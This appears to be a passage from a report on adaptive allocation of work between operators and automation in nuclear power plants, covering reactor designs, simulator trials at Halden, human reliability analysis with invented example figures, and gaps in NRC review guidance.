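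Skraaning and Jamieson first want to find out whether systemic failures cause problems for operators in a realistic simulator. If they do, and the problems matter for safety, the researchers plan to test ways of helping operators, possibly by changing their training. Nuclear operators train mainly to follow procedures, and the researchers suspect that systemic failures call for more problem solving.

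Skraaning, Daniel Odéen and Jamieson were due to present a second HAMMSAT experiment on 6 May 2025, at the Halden programme meeting organised by IFE. The meeting programme lists the subject as operators' responses to systemic automation failure, but gives no design or results. Skraaning's October 2024 presentation explains the purpose and method, but not how operators performed.

Showing that automation makes a fault harder to handle would require comparing the same fault with and without the automation's interference. In the leak example, some operators could face the leak with an active controller and others with a fixed inflow. Researchers could measure how long each group took to identify the leak and how much water the plant had lost by then. A third group, with an active controller and a display of the water balance, would show how far better information could reduce the difficulty.

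## Adaptive allocation in nuclear plants: designs, trials and safety review

Several reactor designs let operators change the division of work during operation, or let the plant's control system change it in response to an event in the plant. None of these designs measures the operators' workload, although the main argument for adaptive allocation is that it would regulate workload.

### Reactor designs with changeable allocation

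General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor has a Power Generation Control System for normal operations. O'Hara and Higgins describe three configurations that the operators select from. In manual operation, the operators decide what to do and do it without help. In semi-automatic operation, the system monitors the plant and the operators' actions and gives advice, but does not operate equipment. In automatic operation, it carries out the control actions.

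Even in automatic operation, the system cannot change a safety system. If a step requires such a change, the system prompts the operator to make it. It also returns to manual operation when it detects an abnormal condition or a major change in the plant, such as a reactor trip (an automatic shutdown).

This is the opposite of what the workload argument implies, since the crew loses automation just when a trip has given it more to do. But it makes sense because the system's programs are for normal operation, and a program for raising power is no use after the reactor has shut down. Separate protection systems respond to the emergency whichever configuration the operators had selected.

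FITNESS, the EDF prototype used in an early experiment with automated procedures, let operators decide during operation how much of a procedure to automate. Its designers thought any fixed level of automation would cause problems because the demands on operators vary. The top-level displays showed goals and the status of major systems, and lower-level ones showed individual components. Operators could reach the relevant automation and procedures at each level.

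O'Hara and Higgins found no published evaluation of FITNESS, although results from the experiment later appeared in a presentation. That experiment compared degrees of automation, so it did not show whether operators benefited from being able to switch between them.

NuScale, an American company, designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors run from one control room. O'Hara and Higgins visited the company in 2016, before the design was complete. Automation would carry out start-up in several sequences. At a checkpoint after each one, the operators would verify that it had worked and then start the next. The automation would also monitor the coolant's concentration of boron, which absorbs neutrons, and recommend corrections that operators could accept, modify or reject.

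These arrangements keep operators involved, but they are static, because operators and automation have the same duties every time. The adaptive features concerned alarms and displays and would not alter who controlled the reactor. After a trip, the affected reactor's alarm system would automatically silence its alarms, and the large overview display would rearrange itself to show information about the event.

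The NRC had approved a minimum of six licensed operators for up to 12 NuScale reactors. *The Challenge of Assessing Human Performance and Human Reliability* (Blackett, Eitrheim and Bye, 2022) describes a later NuScale proposal, from 2020, to use three, which means four reactors per operator instead of two. If an event such as the loss of the grid connection tripped several reactors at once, each operator would have more changes to follow.

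| Design | What can change | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Boiling Water Reactor | How much the system advises or acts in normal operation | Operator's command; return to manual after a trip or abnormal condition |
| FITNESS | How much of a procedure runs automatically | Operator's command |
| NuScale, as of 2016 | Alarm handling and the overview display | Plant event |

O'Hara and Higgins call the industry's systems operator-commanded, but this leaves out changes in allocation triggered by plant events. They are probably right that designers will not use other triggers soon, since a workload trigger would need new sensors or models and evidence that these work for every operator.

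### Handovers in plants already running

Operators have trouble even with changes of control that they command themselves. Fernandes and colleagues summarise research by Hurlen and others on the automatic programs that start up and shut down turbines in Nordic plants. A typical program has about 6 sequences, 15 to 20 main steps and 50 to 70 smaller steps. The researchers interviewed and tested 19 participants from five control rooms.

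Operators were apprehensive about the automation. They described surprising behaviour when they switched from manual to automatic operation, and found it hard to know what to do when a sequence was interrupted. Keeping the programs consistent with revised operating procedures was also difficult. An adaptive system could make this harder, because a revision might affect several configurations and the rules for changing between them.

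The control rooms of France's N4 reactors have a computerised system that selects the emergency procedure according to the state of the plant. During an incident at the Civaux 1 reactor in May 1998, the operators decided to take actions that the current procedure did not require, and they had to work outside the system, which slowed them down. The researchers who reviewed the N4 system also saw signs that operators relied on it too much, accepting its recommendations when in doubt. A system that changes its own strategy therefore needs to let the crew depart from it quickly, and the crew needs enough independent information to know when to do so.

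### Halden's trial of an adaptive procedure

*Impact of Adaptive Automation for Supporting Operation in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Bisio and Bloch, 2023) reports a trial of a prototype that helped one operator carry out a normal operating procedure. According to the fuller account by Fernandes and colleagues, the researchers connected the prototype to a full-scope simulator. Its display combined an overview of the procedure and its progress with current plant information.

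The prototype ran most of the procedure automatically and could adapt to minor deviations from the expected situation. If a disturbance interfered with a step, the prototype stopped and showed the operator what it had detected, giving the operator time to assess and fix the problem. The procedure also had synchronisation points, which operators could use to stay in step with the automation.

In the first round of sessions, each operator had a short introduction to the prototype and a paper copy of the procedure. Most began by using the paper to check what the prototype was doing. They stopped once they saw that the important information was on the screen and that the prototype behaved as expected. When the prototype prompted them to fix a problem, they worked from the screen, and only a few went back to the paper for details.

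The second round was about situation awareness. Operators got to know the prototype as a group, and then each used it alone, this time without the paper procedure. Fernandes and colleagues think the operators came to trust the prototype sooner because they had experienced its adaptive features earlier. Seeing other operators accept it could have had the same effect, and the researchers were not studying trust here.

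Using the paper less saves effort but removes an independent check. Operators in the AP1000 tests sometimes missed wrong indications even while checking. Operators who stop checking because a system has worked well may trust it as much as it deserves, or they may be starting to over-trust it. To tell the difference, researchers would have to make the prototype give a wrong indication after the operators had put the paper away.

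The trial was small and qualitative, and the published accounts give no comparison with a static system. Bisio and Bloch report high acceptance and generally positive feedback, which is a reason to continue development but does not show that adaptive allocation improves safety or performance. The adaptation was also limited. The prototype stopped at a disturbance and waited for the operator, much as Halden's 2009 start-up agent did.

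The operators liked automatic support for long sequences in normal conditions, but tended to take back control in more critical ones. The Advanced Boiling Water Reactor's return to manual operation follows the same pattern. A workload trigger might instead hand work to the automation during a critical sequence, when operators most want to do it themselves. Their preference does not prove that they perform better that way, but designers should expect some of them to resist or override the change.

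Halden has continued this work. For its May 2025 meeting, IFE scheduled a talk by Bisio and Bloch on further studies with the prototype. IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2026* (2025), the draft programme for October 2026, lists a talk by Michael Hildebrandt and colleagues on cooperating with adaptive procedures. Neither programme gives results. In 2024, Fernandes and colleagues planned to consult operators and vendors before building new prototypes, probably for emergency procedures.

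### Assessing human reliability when the allocation changes

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely operators are to fail at an action and how much such failures add to the risk of an accident. The analyst usually works with an event tree, a diagram that begins with an event such as a broken pipe and branches wherever equipment or an operator can succeed or fail. To estimate the chance of failure at a branch, the analyst has to know who is supposed to act, what information they have, and how much time is left.

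Blackett and colleagues explain that analysts start with a nominal probability of error and adjust it for conditions that affect performance. In a simple version, the adjustment is a multiplication:

probability of error = nominal probability × factor for each condition

An invented nominal error probability of 0.001, multiplied by 10 for severe time pressure and by 0.5 for an especially clear display, gives 0.005. In a static design, the analyst can estimate these factors for a known task. In an adaptive design, the factors could be very different depending on whether the operator has been doing related work for half an hour or received the task from the automation a minute ago.

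Fernandes and colleagues see two difficulties. The first is representing changes of control in the event tree. They suggest first analysing the sequence as if people did everything, then adding variants in which the automation takes over some actions. The second is that nobody knows how different amounts of human involvement would affect workload and situation awareness in each variant.

The number of possible divisions of work grows quickly with the number of points at which work can be assigned. If an accident sequence has four points at which either the operators or the automation could do the work, and each assignment is independent, there are 2⁴, or 16, divisions. If the work can also be shared at each point, there are 3⁴, or 81.

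Suppose the sequence requires four actions and all must succeed. Operators who have been doing the work themselves fail at an action 1 per cent of the time. If the automation did the previous action, they fail 5 per cent of the time, because they first have to work out what it has done. The automation fails 0.1 per cent of the time. With these invented figures, and assuming that failures are independent, the chance that at least one action fails is:

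| Who performs the four actions, in order | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Automation, automation, automation, automation | 0.4% |
| Operator, operator, operator, operator | 3.9% |
| Automation, automation, automation, operator | 5.3% |
| Automation, operator, automation, operator | 9.9% |

The alternating division is the worst of the 16 divisions because the operators take over twice. An analyst who studied only the fully manual and fully automatic cases would miss this. If taking over did not increase the error rate, the fully manual case would be the worst, and analysing it alone would set an upper limit. Researchers could therefore help assessors most by measuring how often operators make errors just after a takeover.

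The timing of a transfer also matters. Suppose the crew must complete an action within 20 minutes and needs 8 minutes to assess the situation and act. If the automation hands over the task after 5 minutes, the crew has 7 minutes to spare. If it hands over after 15 minutes, the crew finishes 3 minutes late. The division of work is the same in both cases, so listing the 16 divisions does not describe every possible sequence.

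Operators may also fail to act because they think the automation still has the task. Suppose this happens in 2 per cent of transfers, and a colleague corrects the mistake in time in 80 per cent of those cases. The mistake then goes uncorrected in 0.4 per cent of transfers, which is four times the automation's own failure rate in the example. An analyst who considered only whether the operators and the automation could perform their tasks would miss this source of failure.

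Traditional analysis often looks for steps that operators omit from a procedure. Fernandes and colleagues note that this may be less useful when a computer is expected to handle omissions. They cite research on other problems with computerised procedures, such as transferring to backup procedures, reduced computer functions, and operators who do not follow the computer. An adaptive system could have all three problems, and transfers could happen by design as well as after a breakdown.

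Blackett and colleagues explain why the necessary data are scarce. Analysts usually learn about a task by watching it, talking to experienced operators, walking through it with them, and reading records from working plants, but the first plant of a new kind has no such experience. Blackett and colleagues recommend simulator studies until that experience exists. These studies can reveal new kinds of failure and provide a basis for first estimates, but measuring rare errors would take a great many runs. If crews fail at an action once in 1,000 attempts, 100 simulator runs have only about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one failure.

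### Ways to limit the number of cases

Designers can make the assessor's task easier by restricting how the allocation changes, but each restriction removes some of the flexibility that adaptive allocation is meant to provide. The table shows three possible rules applied to the same four actions and error rates.

| Rule | Possible divisions | Highest chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 16 | 9.9% |
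| Work can return to the operators once, but not go back to the automation | 5 | 7.0% |
| Operators do all four actions, or the automation does | 2 | 3.9% |
| Operators do all four actions after a trip | 1 | 3.9%, or 7.8% if automation was in control before the trip |

A small number of predefined configurations works only if each one assigns the whole set of tasks. If operators can choose a configuration separately for each of four systems, the number of combinations multiplies again. But when each configuration covers every task, a crew that wants help with one pump might also have to accept automation of everything connected to it.

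Allowing work to return to the operators only once prevents repeated takeovers. But if a second fault occurred, the crew could not hand work back to the automation, even if overloaded. The designers could let a supervisor authorise an exception, but the assessor would then have to analyse that too.

A known default in emergencies simplifies the analysis most. The Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, for instance, returns to manual operation, so the assessor knows which control actions the crew will have after a trip. However, the crew must take over at a difficult moment, which raises the chance of failure from 3.9 to 7.8 per cent in the example. If automation were the default instead, the chance of failure would be only 0.4 per cent, but that figure assumes the programs are suitable for the accident. They might not be if it involved a combination of faults that the designers had not considered.

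A safety assessor could also leave the allocation unrestricted and use the worst division's chance of failure for every case, which avoids having to predict how often each division would occur. But if all 16 divisions in the example were equally likely, the average chance of failure would be 5.1 per cent, so this method would almost double the estimated risk. The design would also receive no credit for any benefit of adaptive allocation. The assessor would still have to identify the worst division, which may not be obvious without data on takeovers.

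Designers can combine static and adaptive allocation by letting the allocation change only in normal operation and keeping it fixed for actions that the safety case relies on. The adaptive system could then help during a long start-up without adding branches to the analysis of every accident. The assessor would still need to check that the system could not leave the plant in a dangerous state or the crew unprepared when an accident began. Operators would get no adaptive help in emergencies, so this approach suits designs whose main purpose is to reduce routine work or keep operators in practice.

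### What US guidance covers

In *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, published by the NRC in January 2022, Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes examined whether the NRC's guidance was adequate for reviewing adaptive systems. They looked at NUREG-0711, which covers the process of designing for human operators, and NUREG-0700, which covers the resulting displays, controls and other equipment. They judged each relevant guideline sufficient, sufficient at a high level but in need of improvement, or insufficient.

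| Subject | What the guidance covers | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Function allocation | Giving people work that suits their abilities | Adaptive allocation as an option; roles that change during operation |
| Configurations | Defining everyone's duties in advance | The number of configurations, how long each should last, and what kinds of change to use |
| Triggers | A general warning that switching can disturb operators | Which triggers to use, and where to set invoking thresholds |
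| Displays and controls | Showing current duties and changes; letting operators command a change | Overriding a change made by the system; delegation; redefining configurations during operation |
| Testing | Most of the test method | Operators' tasks that change with the configuration; effects of adaptive automation on their performance |

The guidance is strongest on what operators need to know. Higgins and colleagues examined four guidelines for monitoring and found all of them sufficient. The guidelines call for displays that show who is doing what, warn of coming changes, explain the reasons for them, and report when they have taken place. Reviewers could therefore find that a system announces a change properly but have no specific guidance on whether it should have made the change.

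One guideline recommends predefined roles for people and automation. Higgins and colleagues want it to acknowledge that operators might benefit from adjusting configurations themselves, although such adjustments would make the reliability analysis harder. A reviewer would need to consider the benefit to operators and the harder analysis together, even though different specialists may assess the display and the accident risk.

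Under the testing guidance, applicants identify the operators' primary tasks in each scenario. In an adaptive system, these tasks depend on the configuration, so a single list is not enough. Of the 13 guidelines on testing and validation, Higgins and colleagues found eight sufficient, three needing improvement and two insufficient. They also recommended adding measures of teamwork and of known problems such as the loss of manual skills, which would be hard to test in a short validation exercise.

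The NRC can still approve an adaptive system despite these gaps. Higgins and colleagues say that, until more specific guidance exists, reviewers can adapt existing criteria, apply general human factors principles, or examine the applicant's own tests. Reviewers can also require the final validation, in which crews operate the complete system, to cover every issue with limited guidance.

Relying on tests could take a long time. A crew would need 60 runs, or 120 hours at two hours a run, to try each of the six possible changes between three configurations once in each of ten scenarios. An applicant would probably test only a selection, so the reviewer would have to judge whether it included the most dangerous changes. The reliability analysis could help with the selection by identifying takeovers that leave little time or affect important actions.

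A research report on procedures by ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, has a section on allocation of function and types of electronic procedure. The two subjects belong together because a crew that switches an electronic procedure from displaying steps to carrying them out also changes the allocation of function.

### Newer rules for advanced reactors

In their 2025 review, Dickerson and colleagues repeat the finding that US guidance is insufficient for configurations, triggers and changing roles. Most of the post-1983 allocation methods they found are qualitative and descriptive, which makes it hard to compare many possible divisions of work. They propose using simulators and large language models to improve the methods.

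Dickerson and colleagues also describe a wider meaning of allocation in Part 53, the US licensing rules that the NRC proposed for advanced reactors in October 2024. Applicants would have to show how the design assigns safety functions to active equipment, passive features and the reactor's inherent properties, as well as to people and automation. For example, natural circulation might cool the reactor without a pump or an operator.

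*The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026) reports that the NRC finalised Part 53 in 2026. The rules distinguish plants that need operators to help control an accident from "self-reliant" plants that do not. This distinction could greatly affect the review of adaptive allocation. In a plant that needs its operators, an unclear handover could delay an action on which safety depends, whereas in a self-reliant plant it might interrupt production but leave the main safety functions working.

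People can still contribute to risk in a self-reliant plant. Dickerson and colleagues point out that maintenance staff could leave a valve in the wrong position and so weaken natural circulation. If an adaptive system checked valve positions in one configuration and operators checked them in another, a reviewer would still need to know that the duty was always assigned to either the system or the operators.

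The NRC's guidance is changing too. Morrow and Hughes Green report a fourth revision of NUREG-0700, with criteria for displays, alarms and navigation between screens, but do not say whether it fills the gaps on triggers and configurations. NRC staff are still studying function allocation and autonomous operation. NEA's *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project* lists adaptive procedures and human reliability analysis for advanced reactors as separate topics in Halden's 2024–2026 programme. An experiment that measured operators' errors immediately after an adaptive handover would contribute to both topics.
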